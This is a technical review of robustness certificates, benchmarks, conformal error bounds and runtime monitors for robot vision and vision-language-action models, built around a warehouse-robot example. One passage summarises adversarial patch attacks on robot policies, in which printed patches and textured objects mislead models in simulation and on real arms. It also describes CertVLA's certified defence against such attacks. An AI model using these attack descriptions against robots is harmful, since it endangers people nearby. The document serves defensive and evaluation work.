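The guarantee covers every possible change within the radius, including those made by an attacker who knows the network completely. It holds for the vote, not for the original network alone. It doesn't cover low sun, a turned camera or a worker in an unusual posture. The network also has to recognise people under noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, which usually requires special training and reduces accuracy.

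Nobody knows p exactly, so the computer has to estimate it. To establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same answer. At 30 camera images a second, the network would have to run about 20,600 times a second. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* reports that tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input are usually required, which it considers impractical for large VLAs. Using more copies also increases the radius only a little. At σ = 0.25, it grows from 0.80 with 10,000 unanimous copies to 0.95 with 100,000.

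The same paper extends smoothing to models that generate text or actions, by sorting each output into a class, such as one of a robot's discrete actions, and then voting on the class. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing from pixel noise to changes like rotation and blur. In the simplest case, the computer rotates the copies by random angles instead of adding noise to the pixels, and the radius is measured in degrees. This works best when two changes in a row amount to one change of the same kind, as with shifts. Pixelation and most types of blur lack this property, and *GSmooth* reports lower certified accuracy for them.

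### Camera motion

A robustness radius in degrees or centimetres of camera movement is more useful to a robot maker than one in grey levels. Earlier work on smoothing over camera movements needed a point cloud of the scene, a 3D model made of measured points. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026), from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, needs no point cloud because it covers only flat surfaces, such as runways, road markings and traffic signs. For a flat surface, a formula gives the value of each pixel after any camera movement. The method encloses each of these values between linear bounds and passes the bounds to a formal verifier, so the result is a proof rather than the vote used in smoothing.

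For a network that tells pilots whether the runway is visible, the verifier certified 16% of the test images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. For traffic-sign networks, with rotations of up to 5° or shifts of up to a metre, it certified none, although 178 of the runs timed out. The network may still be correct on an uncertified image, because the bounds include some images that no camera could take. Still, the movements are thousands of times larger than those in the MetaRoom benchmark, which verifiers solved almost completely, and are about as large as a knock to a camera mount would cause. The warehouse robot could use such proofs for signs and floor markings, but not for people, who aren't flat and hide different parts of the background as the camera moves.

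### Sequences of decisions

The certificates so far concern single images, but a robot acts on a series of them. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much a policy's commands can change over a series of states when the camera turns by up to 1° and moves by up to 1 millimetre along each axis.

They freeze the image encoder and compress its output to 32 numbers, because bounds calculated through the entire encoder would be useless. During training, they calculate bounds only for the small network after this bottleneck and penalise wide ranges of possible actions. After training, they measure the actual change in the commands for 200 starting situations, each with 16 states and one random camera position. From these measurements they derive a radius that the largest change in a new series has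 at most a 1% probability of exceeding.

On a task with a bowl and a drawer, the median of this radius over three training runs, measured in the units of the policy's commands, fell from 0.191 with ordinary training to 0.111. In 100 further situations, the radius held in 99% to 100% of cases. But the states came from recordings of undisturbed runs, not from runs in which the displaced camera had already sent the arm off course. The guarantee also assumes that real camera positions follow the same distribution as the random ones. Even a bounded change in the commands can still lead to a collision. Huang and colleagues describe a proof from camera position to action as a further step.

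### A certified defence against patches

Attacks on VLAs work outside simulation. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent studies in which printed patches remained effective across models, tasks and viewpoints, and from simulation to real robots. Another study used three-dimensional objects with patterned surfaces, which stay in view while the arm moves.

CertVLA is a defence with a certificate. Its threat model lets the attacker put anything at all into one square region of limited size, anywhere in the image, and move it between images. The defence uses a fixed set of masks, each of which blanks out part of the image. They lie so close together that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is, but the computer doesn't know which one. It therefore proceeds as follows:

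1. It blanks out one region and records the action that the policy proposes.
2. It adds each mask in turn as a second one and compares the new action with the first.
3. If the action stays nearly the same for every second mask, the robot executes it. Otherwise the computer starts again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so the executed action is close to one that the policy would have chosen without seeing any of the patch. If no first mask passes, the robot uses the best candidate, but without a certificate. A run counts as certified only if every action in it passes.

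Lu and colleagues derive the numerical limit for "nearly the same" from runs without an attack. They chose a setting that allows up to half of these runs to fail the check. A more lenient setting would certify more runs, but with a looser bound on the actions.

The defence was tested in simulation on four vision-language-action models (VLAs). Under patch attacks, OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, completed 94% of the tasks with the defence, all of them with a certificate. π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 91%, and 77% of all tasks were completed with a certificate. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch and in four with one. The defence raised this to six, three of them with a certificate. Ten trials are too few to show that the defence helped, although the drop from nine to four is harder to attribute to chance.

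The certificate guarantees that actions agree, not that the task succeeds. If the policy would have dropped the cup anyway, the defence can certify the actions that drop it. Lu and colleagues prove success only under the extra condition that every run with such closely matching actions reaches the goal, which needs separate evidence. The defence also requires a lot of computation. With 64 masks, one of the configurations they tried, it runs the policy more than 60 times to accept a single action.

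### Measured robustness of vision-language-action models

No certificate exists for most disturbances, so developers have to test. Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves bowls, packages and drawers. Many VLAs complete more than 90% of the standard tasks.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models by changing one factor at a time, and built a benchmark of 10,030 tasks from this work. The success rates for four of the models follow, in per cent.

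| Model | Undisturbed | Camera | Start pose of arm | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

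Some of the camera changes, such as doubling the distance to the scene or moving the camera around it by 15° or more, are too large to happen to a fixed camera by accident. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under camera changes is 59.7% with a second camera on the wrist and 16.8% without it.

The fairly good results for wording are misleading, because the models had learned which movement belongs to which scene and largely ignored the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success on one of the four task groups hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models tended to fetch the soup, and success fell to nearly zero. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports the same pattern. Models with over 90% success on the standard tasks fell to 0% when the testers varied objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings.

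OpenVLA-OFT also did worse under pairs of disturbances than its results for each disturbance alone would predict if the effects were independent. So a manufacturer can't test blur and camera shift separately and infer how the robot copes with both.

Training on varied data helps more with some disturbances than others. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its overall score on the benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the start pose was different. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 66.0% under start pose changes and 69.7% under camera changes for a model that expresses movements relative to what it currently observes rather than in fixed room coordinates.

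Newer models are still fragile. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 disturbances at three strengths, for a total of 93,800 runs. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without disturbance and 40% to 63% with it. The best, π0.5, fell from 97% to 63%. Partly covering the camera image reduced success the most, to a third of the normal rate on average. Delaying commands cut the success rate by about half, which testing the vision network alone would not reveal.

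Some models fail almost completely under particular disturbances, which the averages don't show. Under strong motion blur, π0.5 kept 0.5% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%. Even the mildest irrelevant addition to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to almost nothing, yet five of the seven models kept 60% or more. A robot maker who relies on an overall robustness score could therefore pick a model that fails under the disturbance most common in the building where the robot will work.

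In all of these figures, a collision counts the same as a harmless failure. For *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 75 tasks in which the robot has to avoid obstacles and human hands, hand things to people, grasp objects at safe places or refuse dangerous instructions. Any safety violation ends the run and counts as a failure. They trained eight VLAs on collision-free demonstrations and tested them on the physical tasks. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 51% to 59% of the runs in which it had to steer around hands holding objects. OpenVLA scored close to zero on most tasks.

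Tests of π0.5 among obstacles on a table recorded collisions as well as successes. When the objects were rearranged, its success rate fell only slightly, from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. When the viewpoint was shifted, its success rate rose slightly, to 60.7%, and its collision rate rose to 4.7%. Success rates alone would not have shown either increase in collisions.

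Two other models had to judge from a picture whether an instruction was safe. One of them, RoboBrain 2.0, refused 80% of the openly harmful instructions but only 20% of the most deceptive ones. Cui and colleagues caution that their simulation can't fully reproduce physical contact, hardware delays or the behaviour of real people.

Tests on real robots are much smaller. *SGMR* (2026) compares π0.5 with a new method on an arm that stacks blocks and puts earphones in a box. The two scored almost the same under normal conditions, at 95.6% and 97.8%, but the new method was 8.9 percentage points ahead with image noise or a moved camera. Testing only under normal conditions would have made the choice between them look unimportant.

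### Whether small radii are worth having

The taxiing aircraft example showed why small pixel changes model camera movement poorly. Durand and colleagues add that enlarging the radius doesn't help, because a radius large enough to contain the view from another angle would also contain huge numbers of images that no camera could produce, and no useful network gives the same answer for all of them. The benchmark results support this objection. Robots fail because of changes in viewpoint or starting position, blocked views and blur, and a radius of 0.58 includes none of these at realistic strength.

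Testing can't cover every input in even a tiny region. If each of the 150,528 values in an image can stay the same or move up or down by one grey level, there are about 10^71,800 versions of that image. Random samples from this set are also unlike the ones an attacker would choose. In the smoothing example, random noise typically changes an image by a length of about 97 and the network still answers correctly 99% of the time, but the guarantee covers deliberately chosen changes only up to a length of 0.58. Someone who has tested only with random noise could overestimate the protection against an attacker by a factor of more than a hundred.

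Both sides have a point, but about different threats. Nobody optimises dirt or sunlight to defeat the network, so a good sample of real conditions gives a usable estimate of how often the network fails, and a certified pixel radius adds little. Against an attacker, a sample is weak evidence and a certificate is valuable, provided it covers what the attacker can do. An intruder in a warehouse can put up a poster but would struggle to change every pixel by half a grey level. Certificates for patches and camera movements are therefore much more relevant to robots than the classical radius, even though they currently succeed less often and rest on more assumptions.

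### What an auditor has to specify

An auditor who examines a claim of robustness has to decide which of these threats count. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for such audits from 74 studies, had 128 practitioners rate them, and added one more on the practitioners' suggestion. About 81% of the ratings were positive. One requirement lists what the scope of an audit must define. For the warehouse robot, the entries might look like this:

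| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot detects a standing person between one and six metres away early enough to stop, in at least 99.9% of encounters |
| System boundary | Camera, image processing, this version of the network, brake control |
| Disturbance types | Low sun through the loading door, dust on the lens, motion blur, camera turned by up to 1° |
| Failure modes | Missed person, late detection, wrong distance |
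| Deployment contexts | Two named halls, day and night shifts |
| Assumptions | Staff clean the lens daily; nobody changes the lamps |
| Justified exclusions | Printed attack patterns, because only screened staff enter the halls |

The last row gives a manufacturer the easiest way to make a weak robot look strong. If the exclusion is written down, an auditor can ask whether delivery drivers also enter the halls.

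The auditor also has to specify the strength of each disturbance, the measure and the result that counts as a pass. The tests described above require only the ability to send images to the network and see its answers, but formal verification requires the network's parameters, and judging the training data requires the developer's records. The audit report must state how limited access restricts the conclusion.

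An audit also goes out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues call for a new assessment when the data, users, attacks, model or place of use change, so a software update or a move to another hall would trigger one. The practitioners added one requirement, on parts from other suppliers, which matters for robots because many manufacturers adapt a VLA that someone else trained and may not know which scenes the training covered. The list reflects the literature and professional opinion, and Owotogbe and colleagues haven't yet evaluated whether audits that follow it find more faults.

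## Bounding the errors of perception and prediction

Certificates of robustness limit how much a network's output changes when its input changes. To keep clear of a person or a shelf, a robot also needs a limit on how far a reported position can be from the true one. Certifiable estimation and conformal prediction supply such limits for different quantities. Certifiable estimation applies where geometry links the answer to the measurements, as with the robot's own position or the pose (position and orientation) of a known object. It can prove that no other answer fits the measurements better. No formula describes where a person will walk next or how large a neural network's error in locating them will be, so engineers use conformal prediction, which uses a record of past errors to bound the next one.

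### Fitting a pose to unreliable matches

The warehouse robot can find its own position by matching points in the camera image, such as the corners of shelf labels, with points on a stored map. Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, calls the program that extracts these points the front end and the one that computes the pose from them the back end. The front end is typically a neural network, and it makes errors. For instance, it may match a label to an identical one three metres further on.

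The classical back end picks the pose with the smallest sum of squared errors, which a single false match can ruin. Suppose five matches place the robot at 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 5.0 and 5.1 metres along the aisle, and the last two are false. Least squares gives the mean, 3.22 metres, which none of the matches supports. Truncated least squares limits the damage by capping the penalty for each match. For a candidate position x, it adds up

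min(rᵢ², c²)

over all matches, where rᵢ is the error of match i at x and c is the largest error that a true match should have. With c = 0.5 metres, the position x = 2.0 costs 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.52, and the false matches no longer pull the estimate towards them.

The cap also creates a second valley at x = 5.05, where the function being minimized equals 0.755 and rises in both directions. Most robots use local solvers, which improve a starting guess step by step, so a solver that starts near 5 stays there. Xu, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* that the standard software often returns badly wrong estimates this way without any sign of trouble. Trying every combination of true and false matches would avoid this, but 100 matches allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to try.

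### Certificates from a relaxed problem

Certifiable methods avoid this search by also considering an easier problem. They first write the task in the standard form of minimising xᵀCx over vectors x, subject to conditions xᵀAᵢx = bᵢ. Rotations fit this form, and so does the decision whether a match is true, which can be written as a variable θ with the condition θ² = 1, allowing only +1 and −1.

This problem is hard because it contains products of unknowns. The relaxation treats the matrix of all these products, X = xxᵀ, as a new set of unknowns, in which the cost and the conditions are linear. It still requires X to have no negative eigenvalues, but no longer requires X to equal xxᵀ for some vector x. The relaxed problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum and a solver can find it.

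The relaxed problem permits everything the original permits and more, so its minimum can't be higher than the original's. Suppose the relaxed minimum in the aisle example is 0.52, which is also the objective value at x = 2.0. Then no position can have a lower value, and x = 2.0 is certified as optimal. The candidate x = 5.05 is not certified, because its value is 0.235 above the bound. If the relaxed minimum were 0.40, it would show only that the value at x = 2.0 is within 0.12 of the lowest possible. Researchers call a relaxation tight when the two minima are equal.

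Solving the relaxed problem from scratch is slow, so practical systems let a fast local solver propose a candidate x̂ and then only check it. The checker looks for numbers λᵢ such that the matrix H = C + Σλᵢ·Aᵢ has no negative eigenvalues and Hx̂ = 0. For every permitted x, it then follows that

xᵀCx = xᵀHx − Σλᵢ·bᵢ ≥ −Σλᵢ·bᵢ = x̂ᵀCx̂,

so nothing costs less than x̂. The numbers λᵢ are a mathematical certificate, like the Farkas weights for neural networks.

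*One Ring to Rule Them All* (Yang and Carlone, 2020) presented the first general framework of this kind that tolerates many false matches. In experiments on aligning rotations, shapes, point clouds and meshes, its relaxation of truncated least squares was tight. Solvers at the time could handle only about 20 matches, so the paper also introduced a way to check candidate solutions from other programs, which worked with about 100 matches.

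Problem size remained the main obstacle. According to Xu and colleagues, general-purpose solvers struggle beyond a few thousand dimensions, while building a map can involve hundreds of thousands of variables. Specialists had written faster solvers by hand for individual problems, but Xu and colleagues show that this is largely unnecessary. Robotics programmers usually describe an estimation task as a factor graph, a network that links unknown poses and landmarks to the measurements that constrain them. The relaxed problem has the same graph, with each element replaced by an enlarged version, so GTSAM, a widely used software library, can work on it directly. The program starts with a small enlargement and increases it until it obtains a certificate. On standard mapping benchmarks, it produced results equivalent to those of the hand-built solvers, and implementing an estimator took hours instead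 of months.

Tightening a relaxation usually requires redundant conditions. With these, infinitely many sets of λᵢ satisfy Hx̂ = 0, so the checker can't find the right one just by solving that equation. *Following a Unique Path* (Holmes, Goudar and Barfoot, 2026) presents CP-Cert, a program that moves a short way from the candidate into the interior of the relaxed problem, where the λᵢ are unique, and follows them back. In simulated matching problems, CP-Cert was 100 to 1,000 times faster than solving the relaxed problem directly.

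They tested its reliability in 900 simulated trials with 100 candidate matches each, half of them false. In the 842 trials where the relaxation could reveal the best answer, a local solver called CLIPPER found it 83% of the time. CP-Cert certified nearly all of these answers and none of the wrong ones. RANSAC, a common method that fits poses to small random samples of matches, reached the same optimum in only 22% of trials. (It isn't designed for exactly this cost function.)

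About a fifth of the matches in real stereo camera recordings were false. CP-Cert certified 93% to 94% of the selected sets of matches and every pose computed from them. For images one second apart, the poses were off by 2.1 centimetres and 0.29° on average. Certifying a pose took less than two milliseconds, but certifying the matches took 0.35 to 1 second, or 2 to 4.6 seconds when certification failed. A robot could certify its pose at every image, but would certify the matches too late for the next braking decision.

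### When the best fit is wrong

A certificate of this kind proves that the answer is the best fit to the matches. Suppose that two more false matches, at 5.0 and 5.1 metres, join the five in the aisle. The total penalty is now 0.76 at x = 5.05 and 1.02 at x = 2.0, so a correct certifier will certify the wrong position. Carlone describes how this happens in practice. When a large object moves in front of the camera, most of the points may lie on the object. These points agree perfectly with each other, so the best fit gives the robot's motion relative to the object instead of the floor.

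The noise setting can have the same effect. Holmes and colleagues varied the error that their program tolerates in a true match. When they set it at 30 times the real noise or more, the best fit accepted every match, including the half that were false. The results were good when the setting was between half and twice the real noise. In practice the noise is usually unknown, and the certificate does not show whether the setting is wrong.

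The measurements may also fail to determine the pose. In a long aisle with plain walls, a laser scanner accurately measures the distance to both sides, but every position along the aisle fits the measurements equally well. *Towards Certifiable State Estimation under Observability Degeneracy* (Song, 2026) proves that the relaxation can remain tight in such cases, where ordinary solvers break down, and gives a fast way to certify a candidate. But the certified pose is then one of many equally good ones, so the robot must separately check which directions its sensors measure.

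Carlone calls the conditions under which the best fit is close to the truth an estimation contract. The simplest contract concerns the pose that agrees with the largest number of matches, each to within c. Let n be the number of matches and d the smallest number that determines the pose, which is three for aligning two sets of 3D points. The contract requires that

- at least (n + d)/2 matches are true,
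- every true match has an error of at most c, and
- any d true matches determine the pose, which three points in a line, for example, do not.

With 100 matches, at least 52 must be true. The true pose then agrees with 52 matches, so the winning pose must agree with at least as many. Two sets of 52 out of 100 share at least four members, which means that at least four true matches agree with both poses. The two poses therefore can't be far apart. Carlone's bound on the distance is

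2c·√m / σ,

where m is the number of shared matches considered, and σ measures how firmly the weakest group of m selected matches determines the pose. As the points in that group approach a line, σ approaches zero and the bound becomes useless.

A small example shows why the third condition matters. Carlone fits a plane to 15 points, of which nine lie on the true plane and six on a false one. Nine is just enough to meet the first condition. However, four of the true points lie on the line where the planes cross, so the false plane fits ten points and is chosen over the true plane, which fits nine.

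A robot can't tell how many of its matches are true, so the manufacturer has to show by testing that the front end delivers enough true matches in the operating domain. Even this contract therefore depends partly on statistics. If more than half of the matches may be false, Carlone recommends algorithms that return a short list of poses, at least one of which is probably close to the true pose. In the example of the moving object, the list would contain both the motion relative to the object and the motion relative to the floor.

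### Ranking past errors

None of this helps with the position of a person, which comes straight out of a neural network. Conformal prediction treats the network as a black box. The procedure for the warehouse robot has four steps:

1. The developers freeze the software and choose a measure of error. Here it is the largest distance, at any moment of an encounter, between the position the software reports for the person and the true position. If the software fails to report the person, the error counts as infinite.
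2. They record n encounters that played no part in training, with a reference system that measures the true positions, and calculate the error for each.
3. They choose the allowed failure probability a.
4. They sort the errors and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. This is the bound.

With 999 encounters and a = 1%, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.35 metres, the guarantee is a probability of at least 99% that the reported position stays within 0.35 metres of the true one throughout the next encounter.

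The proof works by ranking the new encounter's error together with the 999 recorded errors. If nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the ten largest, which has a chance of 10 in 1,000. The bound is valid however the network works and however its errors are distributed, but it will be large if the network is bad.

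The guarantee also does not limit the size of the remaining errors. Nine of the 999 recorded errors may exceed 0.35 metres by any amount, so the software could have failed to detect the person in all nine cases without changing the bound.

The number of recordings, n, limits how small the failure probability a can be. If the calculated rank is larger than n, no recorded error has that rank and the bound is infinite. A failure probability of 1% requires at least 99 recorded encounters, 0.1% requires 999, and one in a million requires 999,999. The method is therefore practical for failure rates of a few per cent or per thousand, but not for the rates safety engineers require of a whole safety function.

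The 99% is an average over all the sets of 999 encounters that the developers might have collected, so the true probability for the one set they have may be higher or lower. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a stricter version that holds for the set at hand. For the warehouse, it gives 95% confidence that the true probability is at least about 98.4%. A manufacturer who wants to promise 99% with that confidence has to choose a higher rank or record more encounters.

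The same rule works for forecasts, with the distance between predicted and actual paths as the error. The rule can also set the threshold at which a runtime monitor raises an alarm.

The guarantee depends heavily on whether the error is defined for each moment or for the whole path. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, prove that if each moment of a path has its own bound with failure probability a, the probability of a failure somewhere along k moments can be as high as k·a. For 20 moments at 1% each, the guarantee for the whole path is only 80%. Raising this to 99% in the same way would mean allowing 0.05% per moment, which takes at least 1,999 recordings. The warehouse developers avoid this by ranking the largest error of each whole encounter.

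### What exchangeability requires

The counting argument assumes only that the recorded cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If someone shuffled all 1,000 encounters, nobody could pick out the new one better than by chance. Independent samples from the same unchanging source are exchangeable.

Developers can easily violate this assumption by accident. If they record data in summer for use through the winter, the robot will meet people in thicker clothes and under a lower sun than in the recordings. A thousand consecutive images of one worker amount to a single encounter, because they share the same person, clothing and light. Ranking the errors on those images as if they were separate encounters would give a bound that looks more precise than it is.

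### Average and conditional guarantees

Even when exchangeability holds, the 99% is an average over all kinds of encounters. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in front of the open loading door with low sun, and the error exceeds the bound in 15% of those. If it exceeds the bound in only 0.26% of the others, the overall rate is still 1%. The guarantee holds, but the error is nearly 60 times as likely to exceed the bound in the loading-door encounters as in the rest. The guarantee would also hold if the error exceeded the bound in every encounter of a kind that makes up 1% of the total, as long as it never did so in the others.

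In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) plan paths for robots whose real movements differ from the planner's model. They use recorded runs to bound the largest deviation, then enlarge every obstacle and shrink the goal area by that amount. Any path that works in the tightened problem should also work for the real robot. They point out that the guaranteed probability refers to planning problems drawn at random and is "not a per-task guarantee", so a robot could still fail every day at one particularly slippery corner of a hall. They also acknowledge that the exact error measure would require running every possible control sequence, so they run a selection.

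One remedy is to calibrate separately for each condition. For a 1% error rate, this takes at least 99 recorded encounters per condition, such as meeting a crouching person or meeting someone at the loading door, and the robot has to recognise which condition applies. Covering combinations of conditions soon takes more recordings than any project can collect. Without further assumptions, no amount of data gives a guarantee for each individual encounter.

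Another approach lets the size of the bound vary with the situation. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small network to set the safety margin at each point of a path from 20 features, such as the width of the passage and the density of obstacles. They then calibrate its output with the usual ranking. They tested each method in 1,250 simulated trials in which the laser scanner missed some glass, other objects hid many of the obstacles, and the robot's estimate of its position drifted.

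With one fixed margin, the robot reached its goal in 87.8% of trials, on paths 12.2% longer. With the variable margin, it succeeded in 91.5% of trials, on paths 4.5% longer. Most of the benefit came from keeping more distance at doorways and corners and less in open areas. This also put the robot within 20 centimetres of an obstacle for 2.9% of its path, compared with 1.8% under the fixed margin. The formal guarantee still holds only on average. The variable margin makes the robot more likely to keep enough distance in difficult situations, but doesn't guarantee it.

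### When the robot's caution changes the data

Using the bound violates exchangeability in a more awkward way. Suppose the developers recorded the 999 encounters while the robot drove close to people. They then add 0.35 metres to its safety distance, so it swings wider and brakes earlier. Workers who used to step aside now keep walking, or stop because they can't tell what the robot is doing. Their angles and distances from the detector change, so the recorded errors no longer represent the new encounters. New recordings give a new bound, but applying it changes the driving again.

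Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration until the bound settles. The robot starts without a margin. The developers record a batch of runs, calculate the bound, move most of the way from the old bound to the new one, and record again with the adjusted robot. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if each change in the bound causes a smaller change in the next one. For example, if 10 centimetres of extra margin shifts the next measured bound by 4 centimetres, the following shifts are 1.6 and 0.64 centimetres, and they keep shrinking toward zero. If 10 centimetres of extra margin shifted the next bound by 12 centimetres, the bound might never settle.

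They tested this in simulations where two or three vehicles crossed paths and reacted to each other. The one-off calibration used 1,000 runs, and the repeated one used four rounds of 250. The table gives the results as percentages. A forecast counts as missed if the actual position was outside the bound, and a run counts as successful if the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

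| Method | Two vehicles: missed (15 allowed) | Collisions | Success | Three vehicles: missed (10 allowed) | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bound | – | 43.0 | 57.0 | – | 35.2 | 24.5 |
| One-off calibration | 0.3 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 40.4 | 2.3 | 88.5 |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 87.5 |
| Repeated, predictor retrained each round | 4.1 | 1.5 | 97.0 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 97.0 |

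With two vehicles, the one-off bound was far too large, so the robot made long detours and sometimes neither vehicle moved. With three vehicles, all of which now used bounds, forecast errors exceeded the one-off bound four times as often as they were supposed to. So a manufacturer can't assume that an outdated calibration will be too cautious rather than not cautious enough.

Repeated calibration brought the miss rate close to the target in both cases, but with three vehicles it was still slightly above 10%, and the bounds started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. Retraining the predictor along with the bound worked better. Both versions guarantee safety only after the process converges, which is a concern if the early rounds involve real people.

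Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, remove this weakness by starting with a very large bound and making it smaller only as fast as they can justify. Let r be the current bound, q the one measured under it, and κ a limit on how many metres a person's path can change when the bound changes by one metre. The next bound r′ must cover the measured errors plus any reaction to the change itself:

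r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a simulation with six drones, the initial bound was r = 8 metres and the measured value of q was 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the next bound was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. Setting the next bound to 1.31 metres would have ignored the possibility that the other drones behave differently when this one flies closer. After five rounds, the bound was about 1 metre.

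Their test with a simulated car and pedestrian shows what happens without this precaution. The pedestrian moves away from the car, and the predictor doesn't account for this. The allowed failure rate was 10%. With the cautious rule, the bound settled at about 0.78, and its coverage (the share of cases in which the pedestrian's path stays within the bound) met the 90% target in every round. With a bound of about 0.54 from a single calibration, coverage fell almost to zero. Recalibrating in every round without the extra term eventually restored coverage, but it was close to zero in early rounds.

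The rule is cautious partly so that the guarantee holds for the actual recordings. With 1,000 runs per round and 95% confidence, it takes the 939th smallest error, while the basic rule would take the 901st.

The method's weak point is the constant κ. The method assumes that people's movements change smoothly with the robot's, in proportion to κ, and that κ is known. A worker who jumps back when the robot comes within a metre breaks this assumption, and nobody has a reliable value of κ for workers on a night shift. The proof that the bounds converge also requires κ to be below one third. In the drone experiment κ was 0.6, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the good result there. Every method compared in that experiment avoided collisions, because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of how much caution reduces performance, but little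 evidence about safety.

### Calibrating for changed surroundings

Conditions may also change for reasons unrelated to the robot's driving, such as when the warehouse gets busier before Christmas or the company opens a second hall. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the bound during operation, widening it after misses and tightening it when the predictions hold. It does not assume that new cases resemble old ones, but it guarantees only that the share of misses approaches the target over a long period, so the misses may all come in the first busy week.

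*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) bounds each pedestrian's predicted position with an ellipse instead of a circle, because forecasts can be much less accurate in one direction than in another. The ellipses contained the pedestrians 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points more often than adaptive circles did, while covering 60% less area. Robots evidently give up some space only because the uncertainty is described too crudely.

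*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) aims for a guarantee that holds from the first run in the new environment. It assumes that the robot can measure something that describes the change, such as traffic density. A generative model trained on recordings from several environments produces artificial prediction errors for an environment with the measured value, and ranking these in the usual way gives a bound C. Because the artificial errors won't match the real ones exactly, the method adds a margin to C that depends on the distance between the two distributions. For instance, if every real error has an artificial counterpart within 5 centimetres of it, adding 5 centimetres to C is enough.

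The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with an oncoming vehicle in each lane, and ten environments that differed increasingly from the original one. The generative model was trained on only five of these. A fixed calibration from the original environment led to frequent collisions when the robot planned its path only once, at the start. Artificial errors without the supplement also led to some collisions. With the supplement, coverage stayed at or above the 90% target in all ten environments, and there were almost no collisions.

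When the robot replanned at every step, it avoided most collisions even with the fixed calibration, because it could correct its path as soon as a forecast went wrong. A low collision count is therefore not enough to show that the bound is still valid.

The calculation is slow for a moving robot. Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step, but generating the 500 to 1,000 artificial errors needed for a 90% guarantee raised this to as much as half a second. The simulated vehicles update their controls every 125 milliseconds, and the warehouse robot would cover 75 centimetres in half a second.

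Choosing the size of the supplement is harder. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the distance between the two distributions without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few recordings in the new environment or, if there are none, from the most similar environments already recorded. This works for changes that a manufacturer expects and can measure, such as more people per aisle, but not for changes that the chosen measurement doesn't register, such as a new floor coating that reflects the lamps. Rahaman and colleagues also leave changes caused by the robot's own driving to future work, although a robot that moves to a new hall and gets a new safety margin there faces these and the changes in environment at the same time.

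## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and failures during operation

The error bounds in the previous section hold only while conditions resemble the recordings, and nobody tells the robot when that stops being true. A runtime monitor is software that watches a model in operation and raises an alarm when its input or behaviour looks unfamiliar or wrong. It calculates a score several times a second and compares it with a threshold. In the definition that *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses, the alarm comes at

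T = the earliest time t at which the score s(t) exceeds the threshold,

and T is infinite if that never happens. After an alarm, the robot switches to a fallback, such as stopping, backing off or asking a person. (A safety filter, by contrast, replaces individual dangerous actions.) A good monitor rarely raises an alarm in a successful run and raises it early in a failed one. These aims conflict, because a lower threshold brings more alarms in both.

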